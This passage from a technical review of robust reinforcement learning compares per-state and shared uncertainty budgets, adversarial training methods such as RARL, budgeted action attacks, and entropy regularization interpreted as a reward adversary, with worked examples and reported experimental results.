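An agent that starts in state 1 should take the first action, because the adversary would answer the second with $t = 0$. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, it should take the first action in state 0 and randomize evenly in state 1. Setting $t = 0$ would still hurt the agent in state 1, but would give it a reward of 1 in state 0. The recursion cannot find this policy because it solves each state without considering where the agent starts.

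### How much larger the enclosing set is

Kumar and colleagues use volume to argue that separate budgets are too cautious. Suppose a shared budget allows every change to $n$ numbers whose Euclidean length is at most $\beta$. These changes form a ball. Separate budgets that cover the ball must let each number change by up to $\beta$ in either direction, which gives a cube with sides of $2\beta$. The ball fills 79% of the square in two dimensions, 0.25% of the cube in ten, and about one part in 40 million in twenty. For transition kernels, they show that the ratio shrinks exponentially with the number of states, or of state-action pairs if each pair has its own budget. Most of the extra volume lies near the corners, where every number is close to its limit at once, and they consider such models very unlikely.

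But volume is a poor measure of harm. With a budget of $\beta$ for each of $S$ states, the largest change has length $\beta\sqrt{S}$, so dividing any change in the enclosing set by $\sqrt{S}$ gives a change inside the ball. Because damage is linear in the reward changes, a change in the enclosing set can do at most $\sqrt{S}$ times as much damage as the worst change in the ball. This factor is ten for 100 states, which is serious, but it does not grow exponentially with the number of states.

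The comparison also gives both sets the same radius, which a planner choosing separate budgets would not have to do. Suppose a planner has estimated 100 rewards, each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, and wants a set that contains the true rewards with 95% probability. A ball needs a radius of 11.2, while a cube needs to extend only 3.5 in each direction. If visits are scaled to sum to 1, so that losses are per step, an adversary limited to the cube can lower any policy's reward by 3.5. An adversary limited to the ball can lower it by 11.2 if the policy collects the same reward at every step, but by only 1.1 if the policy spreads its visits evenly over all 100 rewards, because the adversary then has to spread its budget as well.

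So at equal coverage, the shared budget is less pessimistic about policies with spread-out visits and more pessimistic about concentrated ones. The cube has about $10^{19}$ times the volume of the ball, but this ratio is a poor measure of which set is more cautious for a given policy. The calculation also depends on the errors being independent. If a miscalibrated sensor lowers all the rewards together, the corner of the cube where every reward is lowest is no longer unlikely, and it is the case to prepare for. An experiment by Gadot and colleagues comes closer to a fair test by comparing separate and shared reward budgets over a range of radii.

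### Limits on the number of deviations, and common factors

Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed an early compromise in 2012, in a paper called *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*. They kept a separate uncertainty set for each state but limited how many states could deviate from the nominal model. Grand-Clément describes an adaptive version, in which the adversary may depart from the nominal kernel $\hat P$ at most $k$ times along any path. The agent sees how many departures the adversary has used, and the planner adds this count, $j$, to the state:

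$$v(s,j) = \max_a \min\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s,a)\,v(s',j),\ \ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s')\,v(s',j+1)\Big] \Big\}.$$

The first term is the value if the adversary leaves the model unchanged, and the second is the value if it uses one of its departures. Once $j = k$, only the first term remains. The enlarged problem has $k+1$ copies of each state, and its budgets are again separate, so standard methods solve it.

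The same limit can also apply to rewards. Suppose the agent in the two-route example makes ten trips, and the adversary can cut the reward by 0.5 on at most two of them, after seeing which route the agent takes. The agent should always take A, which guarantees a total of 9, compared with 5 if the adversary could cut the reward on every trip.

The limit works like a shared budget, except that this adversary reacts to the actual path, so it does not need to predict visits. The agent has to know when a departure has occurred, and Grand-Clément points out that it usually cannot tell this from the next state alone. The limit also counts departures regardless of size. Taken literally, it excludes almost any kernel estimated from data, because small errors occur in nearly every state.

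In 2016 Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalized the idea to $k$-rectangular sets. In these, the adversary's choices in the states visited so far can restrict its options in the remaining ones, and at most $k$ different sets of remaining options can arise. The planner again adds the current set of options to the state.

Goyal and Grand-Clément took a different approach in a paper published in 2023, in which a few common factors determine all the transitions:

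$$P(s'|s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_{sa}(i)\, w_i(s').$$

The weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known and non-negative, and they sum to 1 for each state-action pair. The adversary chooses each factor $w_i$, a distribution over next states, from a separate set for that factor. Changing one factor alters the transitions of every state-action pair with positive weight on it, so the states are strongly coupled.

This coupling does not restrain the adversary if the reward depends only on the current state and action. For any value function $v$, the adversary wants each factor to put its probability on low-value states, and the same choice is worst for every state-action pair. Grand-Clément shows that the worst-case return of any stationary policy is therefore the same as if every pair had its own budget. If the reward also depends on the next state, the worst factor can differ between pairs, and finding the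 worst-case return is NP-hard even with a single factor. Grand-Clément found the proof of this with the help of ChatGPT. The agent may also need memory. In a two-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the best stationary policy guarantees a return of −3.33, while a policy that uses an early observation to guess the factor guarantees −2.66.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang studied the limits of such classes in 2024. In Kumar and colleagues' summary, factor-based and k-rectangular sets are either equivalent to a separate budget for each state or intractable. Ho and colleagues describe the result more generally, saying that separate budgets are essentially the only structure that allows state-by-state planning without restrictions on the rewards. The exact version in Grand-Clément's notes is that the robust Bellman recursion is correct for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors if and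 only if the uncertainty set has a separate budget for each state once all mixtures of its members are included. Planning with a shared budget therefore requires a different method, special rewards, or an agent that can observe more.

### How hard the problem is with separate budgets

Some versions of the problem remain difficult even with separate budgets. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, asks whether any policy can guarantee a given return when linear constraints define the uncertainty sets. With a budget per pair, one can compute the worst-case return of a fixed deterministic policy in polynomial time, so the question is in NP. If the discount factor is also fixed, robust policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, finds an optimal policy in polynomial time. With a budget per state, where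 the agent may have to randomize, Pérez shows only that the question is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A polynomial-time algorithm that works for every discount factor would settle the long-standing open question of whether parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs, can be solved in polynomial time.

These results concern exact answers, but most applications need only approximate ones. For several common types of per-state set, Ho and colleagues' algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary planning.

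## From 2017: adversaries trained as a second player

The robust Bellman recursion needs a table of states and a worst-case calculation for each one. Such a table is impossible for a simulated two-legged robot, whose state consists of 17 continuous numbers. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced RARL, which replaces the calculation with a second neural network that pushes the robot while the agent tries to control it. Both learn by trial and error.

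RARL treats errors in a simulator as missing forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts like an extra force on the robot's feet. An agent that can withstand any push of limited strength should therefore also cope with many errors in mass or friction, without anyone having to list them in advance.

### Two networks in alternation

At each step, both networks observe the state $s$. The agent chooses an action $a$, the adversary chooses a force $w$, and the simulator returns the next state and a reward $r(s,a,w)$. The agent receives $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$. Training repeats two phases:

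1. Hold the adversary fixed, collect runs in which both networks act, and update the agent to increase its return.
2. Hold the agent fixed, collect new runs, and update the adversary to lower that return.

Each phase consists of several updates with TRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy. Unlike the oracle algorithms of 2003, RARL keeps only the latest version of each player. A cap on the force sets the adversary's strength, and a cap of zero gives ordinary training.

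Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies from different random starting points for each of five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The table gives the average reward of each method's best policy when nothing disturbs it.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
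| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

The best RARL policy scored 7% higher on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on Walker2d, but about 1% lower on Swimmer and Hopper. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL scored higher on all four tasks. Some of its benefit therefore came from making poor training runs rarer.

RARL policies also kept more of their reward when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction after training. They did better against new adversaries trained to defeat them as well, although RARL had already trained them against adversaries of the same kind.

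### What the adversary learns

Against a fixed agent, the adversary faces an ordinary decision process, as in the previous section, so reinforcement learning can find the most harmful pushes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, use this fact to train adversaries that falsify observations, and the same construction works for forces. It merges the agent and the simulator into one environment with

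$$P_\pi(s'|s,w) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a,w), \qquad r_\pi(s,w) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,r(s,a,w).$$

Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the adversary in this environment, and it only has to run the agent, not inspect its network. The agent's return against an optimal adversary would be its worst-case return. A trained adversary only approximates the optimal one, so the agent's return against it is an upper bound on the worst case, and a better adversary might lower the return further.

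The adversary can learn to plan ahead. On the pendulum task, when the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, Pinto and colleagues' adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so that the agent had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would have done less harm because the agent could have recovered by slowing down.

RARL's adversary has no table of visitation frequencies, but these frequencies shape its training. Suppose it applies the force $\mu_\phi(s)$ in state $s$, where $\phi$ stands for its network's parameters. The gradient of the agent's long-run cost $J$, which shows how to change $\phi$ to do more harm, is then

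$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\big[\nabla_\phi \mu_\phi(s)\,\nabla_w Q(s,w)\big|_{w=\mu_\phi(s)}\big].$$

Here $d$ is the distribution of the agent's visits under attack, and $Q(s,w)$ is the long-run cost of applying force $w$ in state $s$. States that the agent visits often contribute most to the gradient, and states it never reaches contribute nothing. The adversary therefore learns most about frequently visited states, and may be ineffective at first when the agent changes its policy and reaches new ones.

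RARL caps the adversary's force separately at each step, so the adversary never has to choose where to use a limited budget. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describe RARL as effectively giving each state-action pair a separate budget. A separate budget for each state would be a more accurate description, because the adversary chooses its force without seeing the agent's current action.

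The same applies to many later methods. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes learned adversaries as fundamentally similar, differing mainly in what they perturb. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, lets an adversary change each component of the agent's action by up to $\epsilon$, again with a new allowance at every step.

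### Why alternating training can fail

In the two-route example, alternation can cycle. Suppose the adversary must spend its whole budget of 0.5 on one route, and each player switches fully to its best response on its turn. The agent takes A, so the adversary cuts A. The agent moves to B, the adversary cuts B, and the agent goes back to A. Whenever training stops, the agent is left with a policy that always takes a single route, which guarantees less than the even mixture does. RARL's updates are smaller than these complete switches, but the method does not rule out such cycles.

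One remedy is to make the adversary learn much faster than the agent, so it can find its best response to every small change in the policy. The adversary then applies the cut to whichever of A and B the agent takes more often, and the agent shifts toward the other until it settles close to the even mixture. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) proves that training with separate learning speeds converges to the most robust policy in the setting it studies. It also reports that, in a small poker game and simulated sumo wrestling, this method gave more stable results than training at a single speed.

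An agent can also specialize too much against its current opponent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains the agent against a group of adversaries and updates only the most harmful ones. RARL agents coped fairly well with random noise in their actions, but the group-trained agents were stronger against learned adversaries. Updating every adversary in the group worked poorly, even when the test opponent was the group's most harmful member.

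An adversary that is too strong causes a separate problem. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always stop the agent from completing its task. The agent then gets the same poor result whatever it tries, so it has nothing to learn from. It may also learn to stay away from its goal if doing so avoids the worst outcomes.

### A budget to spend over time

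A limit on the total perturbation forces the adversary to choose its moments. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared the two kinds of limit for an attacker that alters the commands an agent sends to its motors. With a per-step limit, each perturbation $\delta_t$ must satisfy $\|\delta_t\| \le b$. With a shared limit, the sizes of all perturbations within a time window must together fit a budget $B$. The attacker knows the agent's network, has a copy of the simulator, and spends the shared budget as follows:

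1. Run copies of the agent and simulator to the end of the window, and use gradients to find a harmful perturbation for each step.
2. Reduce the sizes of these perturbations until they fit the budget.
3. Apply only the first perturbation to the real agent, subtract its size from the budget, and plan again with a shorter window.

Suppose the gradients give perturbations of size 3, 1 and 0 for the next three steps, each unit of perturbation lowers the agent's reward by 3, 1 and 0 respectively, and the sizes may add up to at most 2. The closest perturbations within this budget have sizes 2, 0 and 0, and they lower the reward by 6. Splitting the same total into equal limits of 2/3 per step would lower it by only about 2.7. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, too, the shared budget reduced the agent's reward significantly more than per-step limits with the same total. This is compatible with separate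 budgets being pessimistic in the previous section, because each state's limit there was as large as the entire shared budget.

Lee and colleagues attacked already trained agents and did not train new ones against the attack. A learned adversary could work under the same kind of limit if its state included its remaining budget, just as the planner in the previous section handled a limit on the number of deviations by adding a count to the state.

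A budget over time still differs from a shared budget for changing the model. Suppose an agent passes one fork on nine trips out of ten and another fork on the tenth. Permanently cutting the reward at a fork by 0.5 lowers the agent's average reward per trip by 0.45 at the busy fork and 0.05 at the quiet one, so the adversary should choose the busy fork. If the adversary instead uses up budget each time the agent meets the cut, a budget of 0.5 removes 0.5 of reward at either fork, because frequent visits increase the harm and the budget used by the same factor. An adversary with a budget over time therefore looks for moments when a single push does unusual damage, such as when a walking robot is off balance, and these need not occur in the states the agent visits most.

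Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, put a price on the total perturbation instead of capping it. Their adversary maximizes the ratio $J_1/J_2$, where $J_1$ is the agent's accumulated cost and $J_2$ is the accumulated squared size of the pushes. Taking the logarithm gives the gradient

$$\nabla_\phi \ln \frac{J_1}{J_2} = \frac{\nabla_\phi J_1}{J_1} - \frac{\nabla_\phi J_2}{J_2}.$$

A stronger push therefore helps the adversary only if it raises the agent's cost by a larger percentage than it raises $J_2$. As written, the ratio grows without limit as the pushes shrink to nothing, because the agent has some cost even without an adversary. The actual training update adds 1 to the magnitude of each denominator, which keeps the penalty on very small pushes from growing without limit.

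Lee and Lee tested the method on two balancing tasks with 20 training runs each. On a double pendulum with no force applied during testing, its average cost was 0.08, compared with 0.91 for the best of six alternatives. Under a constant push of 4 units, its cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL, and the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for the five methods in the main comparison. On the easier single pendulum, however, RARL had lower costs both without a push (0.59 against 1.91) and under the strongest push (28.5 against 34.1). Lee and Lee suggest that the method helps most where an unrestrained adversary would disrupt training most. Their tests used fixed pushes and altered masses, so the results do not measure worst-case performance.

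### Attacks that leave enough reward

Schott and colleagues limit the consequences of an attack as well as its size. In their motivating example, an adversary that controls the agent's movements on a narrow bridge can make crossing impossible. If there is another route, the agent should learn to take it, but if the bridge is the only way to the goal, the agent can learn only that trying is useless.

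The researchers therefore require an attack $\xi$ to preserve a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference between the nominal return and the worst-case return:

$$Q_\xi(s,a) \ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{nominal}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

Each $Q$ is the return an agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if it has adapted as well as possible to the conditions. With $\alpha = 0$ the adversary has its full power, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is not allowed to reduce the achievable return at all. In the two-route example with a separate budget of 0.5 per route, $\alpha = 0.6$ means the adversary must leave a return of at least 0.8 on A and 0.7 on B, so it can cut each by only 0.2.

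The choice of $\alpha$ also determines how much nominal reward the agent gives up for safety. When the attacks push returns close to their floors, the agent switches to a safer action if its worst-case advantage is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times its nominal disadvantage (1.5 times for $\alpha = 0.6$). But if the original adversary could reduce every action to the same minimum return, no action would have a worst-case advantage and the nominal policy would remain optimal, as the researchers acknowledge.

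They demonstrate the method for dynamics on a small grid with one goal and several hazards. With ordinary planning the agent reaches the goal, but with robust planning that gives each state-action pair a large separate budget, it avoids the path there. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the agent reaches the goal while taking the uncertain dynamics into account. The planner starts with the full budget for every pair and shrinks it wherever an attack would leave too little reward. Each pair keeps its own budget, which depends on how much harm an attack there could do, not on how often the agent visits. The procedure may settle on a solution that is only locally stable.

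For larger problems, a neural network estimates the return for different attack sizes, and the adversary uses these estimates to decide how strongly to attack in each state. Schott and colleagues tested this version only with attacks on observations, where $\alpha = 0.6$ worked best, and left attacks on dynamics to future work.

### Reweighting a set of simulators

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, combine a separate budget for each state-action pair with one that covers all states. Both limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For each pair, the adversary may choose any distribution over next states within a divergence $\epsilon$ of the nominal one, $\hat p$. The most harmful choice has the form

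$$p_\eta(s'|s,a) \propto \hat p(s'|s,a)\,e^{-\eta V(s')},$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state and $\eta$ is as large as the budget allows. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.8 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. Setting $\eta = 1$ doubles the chance of the bad state to 40%, which uses a budget of about 0.11. A network called AdvNet predicts $\eta$ for each state and action, and the method uses it to reweight sampled next states. This avoids having to train an adversary that pushes the robot.

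The other budget applies to an ensemble of simulators with different physical parameters, such as mass or friction. Simulator $k$ receives the score

$$h_k = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} p_k(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),$$

which is the average value of the states it leads to from where the current policy goes. The adversary then weights the simulators by $w_k \propto \rho_k e^{-\beta h_k}$, where $\rho_k$ is the original weight and a budget $\kappa$ on the KL divergence between the new and original weights determines $\beta$. Low-scoring simulators therefore appear more often in training.

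This part of the method is much closer to a global adversary. The same weights apply in every state, so the adversary cannot choose the worst simulator for each state, and how often the agent visits each state determines which simulators count as harmful. But the score uses only one step from each simulator and then applies the same value estimates to all of them, so it can miss damage that builds up as altered dynamics take the agent to different states.

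Kim and Sreenath tested the method on Walker2d by scaling mass, inertia, friction and motor torque from 0.5 to 1.5 times their nominal values. Between 0.8 and 1.2, the range covered in training, the method performed about as well as PPO, a standard method without an adversary. Outside that range it outperformed PPO, RARL and two methods that train on randomly varied simulators. Removing either AdvNet or the reweighting made the agent less robust, and removing both caused the steepest decline.

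They also trained a simulated quadrotor to carry a load on a cable along a set path. The harder test doubled the largest load and cable values from training and used random disturbances up to twice as strong. The table gives the average tracking error in successful flights and the crash rate in the harder test.

| Method | Error, training conditions | Error, harder test | Crashes, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
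| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with random simulators | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt, which trains on the worst simulated runs | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| Kim and Sreenath's method | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

The errors exclude crashed flights, which probably makes the methods that crashed often look more accurate than they were. The crash rates are also uncertain. Kim and Sreenath say the rates are based on 20 episodes, which could not produce rates of 12% or 16% unless the figures combine several sets of flights. If there were only 20 flights, a method could have a true crash rate as high as 14% and still plausibly record no crashes. The method also needs more computation per training step than PPO, because it runs every simulator in the ensemble to calculate the weights.

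## 2021 and 2022: regularizers reinterpreted as reward adversaries

Pinto and colleagues had to train their adversary as a second network. Several papers from 2021 and 2022 showed that many standard training methods already imply an adversary, and that a formula gives its best move. These methods add a term to the return, called a regularizer, that rewards or penalizes some property of the policy. The most common regularizer rewards policy entropy, the randomness of the agent's choice of action in each state. Researchers had used it mainly to encourage exploration but had noticed that the resulting policies also coped well with disturbances. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) lists only four earlier works that relate regularization to robustness in reinforcement learning.

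### From a penalty to an adversary

Suppose the agent maximizes $\langle d, r\rangle - \Omega(d)$, where $\Omega$ is a convex penalty on its visitation frequencies. Convex means that the graph of $\Omega$ never falls below any of its tangents. The derivation uses a second function, the convex conjugate of $\Omega$:

$$\Omega^*(\delta) = \max_{d}\ \big\{\langle d, \delta\rangle - \Omega(d)\big\}.$$

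Here $\delta$ is a table of reward cuts, in which negative entries are increases, and $\langle d, \delta\rangle$ is the return that a policy with visits $d$ loses to them. The conjugate is the most by which this loss can exceed the penalty, over all tables $d$. Three steps lead to the adversary:

1. By definition, $\Omega^*(\delta) \ge \langle d,\delta\rangle - \Omega(d)$ for every $d$ and $\delta$. Rearranging gives $\Omega(d) \ge \langle d,\delta\rangle - \Omega^*(\delta)$.
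2. For any given $d$, the two sides are equal if $\delta$ is the gradient $\nabla\Omega(d)$, the table of rates at which the penalty grows with each visitation frequency. Because $\Omega$ never falls below its tangent at $d$, no other table gives a larger value in the definition of $\Omega^*(\delta)$.
3. The penalty is therefore the maximum of $\langle d,\delta\rangle - \Omega^*(\delta)$ over all $\delta$. Subtracting it from the return gives

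$$\langle d, r\rangle - \Omega(d) = \min_{\delta}\ \big\{\langle d, r-\delta\rangle + \Omega^*(\delta)\big\}.$$

On the right-hand side, an adversary cuts the reward by $\delta$, and the agent receives $\Omega^*(\delta)$ in compensation. The adversary's best choice is $\delta = \nabla\Omega(d)$. A fixed budget is the special case in which $\Omega^*(\delta)$ is zero for allowed cuts and infinite for all others. The penalty $\Omega(d)$ is then the largest loss the adversary can cause, like the losses that Gadot and colleagues list for separate reward budgets.

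Suppose the two routes have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and the penalty is half the sum of the squared visitation frequencies. Its conjugate is half the sum of the squared cuts, and the adversary does best by cutting each route's reward by exactly how often the agent takes that route. If the agent takes A three times in four, the cuts are 0.75 and 0.25. They lower the agent's return by 0.625, but the conjugate adds back 0.3125, so the net loss is 0.3125, which equals the penalty. The agent does best by taking A with probability 0.55, and the cuts then leave both routes with a reward of 0.45.

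Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove the general version in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*. For any convex penalty, the best regularized return is the same whether the agent or the adversary moves first, as in the matrix games of 2003. The regularized policy is also an optimal policy for the adversary's final choice of reward. Under a technical condition that common regularizers satisfy, this reward can take the form

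$$r'(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

for some function $V$ of the state. Every policy has the same return under such a reward, just as every mixture of the two routes earns 0.45 in the example. The adversary has removed any reason to prefer one policy to another.

### The adversary behind policy entropy

Now let the penalty be

$$\Omega(d) = \tau \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}, \qquad \pi(a|s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{d(s)},$$

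where $\pi_0$ is a reference policy and $\tau$ sets the strength. This is the KL divergence between the two policies in each state, weighted by visits. If the reference policy chooses uniformly among the same number of actions in every state, the penalty differs from an entropy bonus only by a constant and leads to the same policy. The gradient gives the adversary's best move, which Brekelmans and colleagues write as

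$$\delta(s,a) = \tau \log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}.$$

The adversary cuts the reward of actions that the agent takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises the reward of the others. These changes don't depend on how often the agent visits the state, because doubling the visits doubles the penalty there and leaves the penalty per visit the same. It is therefore the local adversary from the first section, and it makes the same cuts at a fork the agent meets on every trip as at one it meets once in a hundred trips, if the agent's action probabilities are the same at both.

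With $\tau = 0.1$ and a uniform reference, the best policy in the two-route example takes A with probability 0.73. The adversary lowers A's reward by 0.038 and raises B's by 0.062, so both are worth 0.962. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that, for the optimal policy, these adjustments give all the actions the policy uses in a state the same long-run value. Ortega and Lee had described this equality for single decisions in 2014.

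Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this adversary in a grid world with a reward of 5 at the goal and −1 for stepping in water. Just to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. A large $\tau$ protects the agent against larger reward changes but lowers its regularized return. With a small $\tau$, the policy is almost deterministic.

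### Four descriptions of the same adversary

The worst reward is one member of an uncertainty set, and researchers have described the rest of the set in different ways. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) analyse the entropy bonus without a reference policy. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) look for reward ranges, one for each action, that reproduce a given regularizer. The table compares their sets with those of Husain and colleagues and of Brekelmans and colleagues.

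| Analysis | Limit on the reward cuts $\delta$ | Is the nominal reward allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and Levine, with $\tau = 1$ | $\log\sum_a e^{\delta(s,a)}$, added up over the agent's visits, is at most $\epsilon$ | Only if $\epsilon$ is large enough |
| Husain and colleagues | No fixed limit, but a price of $\tau\max_s\big[\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\delta(s,a)/\tau} - 1\big]$ | Yes, at no cost |
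| Brekelmans and colleagues | $\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\delta(s,a)/\tau} \le 1$ in every state | Yes |
| Derman and colleagues | $\delta(s,a) \le \tau\log\big(\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_0(a\mid s)\big)$ for every action | Only if $\pi = \pi_0$ |

In Brekelmans and colleagues' set, each state has a separate budget that its actions share, so lowering one action's reward requires raising another's. Husain and colleagues count only the largest penalty across states, so the adversary can make changes with the same penalty in every other state without increasing the total. This also works much like a budget per state. Derman and colleagues give each action a minimum reward, which depends on the policy, but no maximum. In the two-route example, the minimum is 0.962 for both routes, which rules out B's nominal reward of 0.9.

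Eysenbach and Levine's limit on the adversary looks like a shared budget. As with the budget over time in the previous section, the adversary gains nothing by making larger changes in states the agent visits often, although they point out that it can see where the agent goes and do this. If it cuts every reward in a state by the same amount, each unit of budget lowers the return by one unit, however often the agent visits that state. The worst-case return is therefore the entropy-regularized return minus $\epsilon$. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem leaves out this constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best for a fixed budget but lowers the guarantee.

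Brekelmans and colleagues explain that leaving out the reference policy also has odd consequences. With a plain entropy bonus and $\epsilon = 0$, the worst rewards in the two-route example are 1.031 for both routes, so the agent is "robust" only to changes that improve on the nominal rewards. Eysenbach and Levine were surprised to find that a larger entropy weight $\tau$ shrinks the set of rewards to which the agent is robust. Measuring entropy against a uniform reference subtracts 0.069 from both rewards in the example and leaves the policy unchanged. The set then contains the nominal reward and grows with $\tau$.

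### Experiments with altered rewards

Husain and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus, on altered rewards and tested it on the true ones. In a pendulum task, they added about 5 to every reward of −5 or less, which made poor positions more attractive. Some entropy regularization gave better results than none, but too much reduced performance. Results on a simulated cheetah task followed the same pattern. The researchers chose one kind of alteration by hand for each task, so these results do not measure the worst case.

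Eysenbach and Levine evaluated agents on four control tasks under the worst-case reward $r - \log\pi$. Only the agents trained with an entropy bonus did well. This result was almost guaranteed, because the expected return under that reward is the entropy-regularized return.

A more informative test used ten small problems, each with five actions and five possible reward tables. Eysenbach and Levine looked for a nominal reward whose implied uncertainty set contained all five tables, then trained with an entropy bonus on that reward. On average, this achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward. Planning for the lowest reward of each action separately achieved 56%, less than the 60% from choosing at random. The lowest rewards for different actions can come from different tables, so this method used a combination of rewards that could not occur.

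### Changes to the dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine also derive a lower bound on the return when the adversary changes the transition kernel from $P$ to $\tilde P$. They assume that rewards are positive and that an episode has $T$ steps. The proof turns the change in dynamics into a change in rewards:

1. Write the return under $\tilde P$ as an average over runs under $P$, weighting each run by how much more or less likely $\tilde P$ makes it.
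2. Take the logarithm and move it inside the average, which can only lower the result. Each transition now has a reward cut of $\log(P/\tilde P)$.
3. Apply the result for reward adversaries to these cuts.

With the constant $\epsilon$ restored, the bound is

$$\text{worst-case return} \ \ge\ T \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\tfrac{1}{T}\log r(s_t,a_t) + H(P(\cdot|s_t,a_t)) + H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Big] - \epsilon\Big),$$

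where $H$ is entropy and the expectation is under the nominal model. It holds for every kernel for which $\log\sum_{a,s'} P(s'|s,a)/\tilde P(s'|s,a)$, added up over the agent's expected visits, is at most $\epsilon$. The adversary can make a large change in a few states or small changes in many.

To maximize this bound, the agent has to train on the logarithm of the reward plus a bonus for unpredictable transitions, instead of the original reward. Calculating the bonus requires knowing the dynamics, unless every transition is equally random. In the paper's example with normally distributed noise, the uncertainty set excludes even the nominal model, because a kernel with unchanged variance would need an infinite budget. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that entropy-regularized agents may not be robust to more conventional uncertainty sets, such as those that limit the KL divergence.

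Their simulations are more encouraging than the bound. They trained a robot to put a peg in a hole, then searched for the hole position that was worst for each policy. Policies with and without an entropy bonus almost always succeeded when the shift was small, but only those with the bonus succeeded when it was 1.5 or 2 cm. Neither succeeded with larger shifts. In a task where a robot pushes a puck to a goal, the researchers moved the puck after 20 steps, and only the policy with the largest entropy weight withstood the larger displacements. When they changed the robots' masses in other tasks, a large entropy weight did at least as well as two methods that train an explicit adversary.

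One reason is that entropy-trained agents learned several ways to complete a task. If an obstacle blocked one route, some of their attempts still succeeded, whereas the agent trained without entropy always took the same route and hit the obstacle. Adding constant noise to that agent's actions worked less well than entropy training because the noise also pushed the agent into low-reward areas. The entropy-trained agent acted less randomly near those areas and more randomly later. But the agents appear to have trained on the standard task rewards instead of the ones the bound requires, so the simulations do not test the bound directly.

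### A regularizer that depends on the value function

Derman and colleagues start from the uncertainty set and derive the regularizer it requires. When each state has its own budget for reward changes, the regularizer is the norm of the action probabilities described in the section on separate budgets. Reward changes do not affect how often a policy visits each state, so an agent can train with this regularizer using only runs from the nominal model.

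For dynamics, the action probabilities are not enough, because the harm from sending the agent elsewhere depends on the value of where it lands. Suppose the adversary changes the kernel in state $s$ by a table $D(s'|s,a)$. The value equation for that state then changes by

$$\gamma \sum_{a,s'} D(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a|s)\,v(s').$$

If the Euclidean length of the table is at most $\alpha_P(s)$, the largest possible loss is $\gamma\,\alpha_P(s)\,\|\pi(\cdot|s)\|\,\|v\|$. With a reward budget of $\alpha_r(s)$ as well, the worst-case value satisfies

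$$v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big] - \|\pi(\cdot|s)\|\,\big(\alpha_r(s) + \gamma\,\alpha_P(s)\,\|v\|\big).$$

The planner can apply this equation repeatedly, like the ordinary one, without searching for the worst kernel each time. On a 25-cell grid, Derman and colleagues' method took 0.03 seconds to plan. Ordinary planning took 0.01 seconds, and a robust planner that solved a minimization problem at every update took about 100 seconds. Ho and colleagues' specialized algorithms would be harder to beat than that robust planner.

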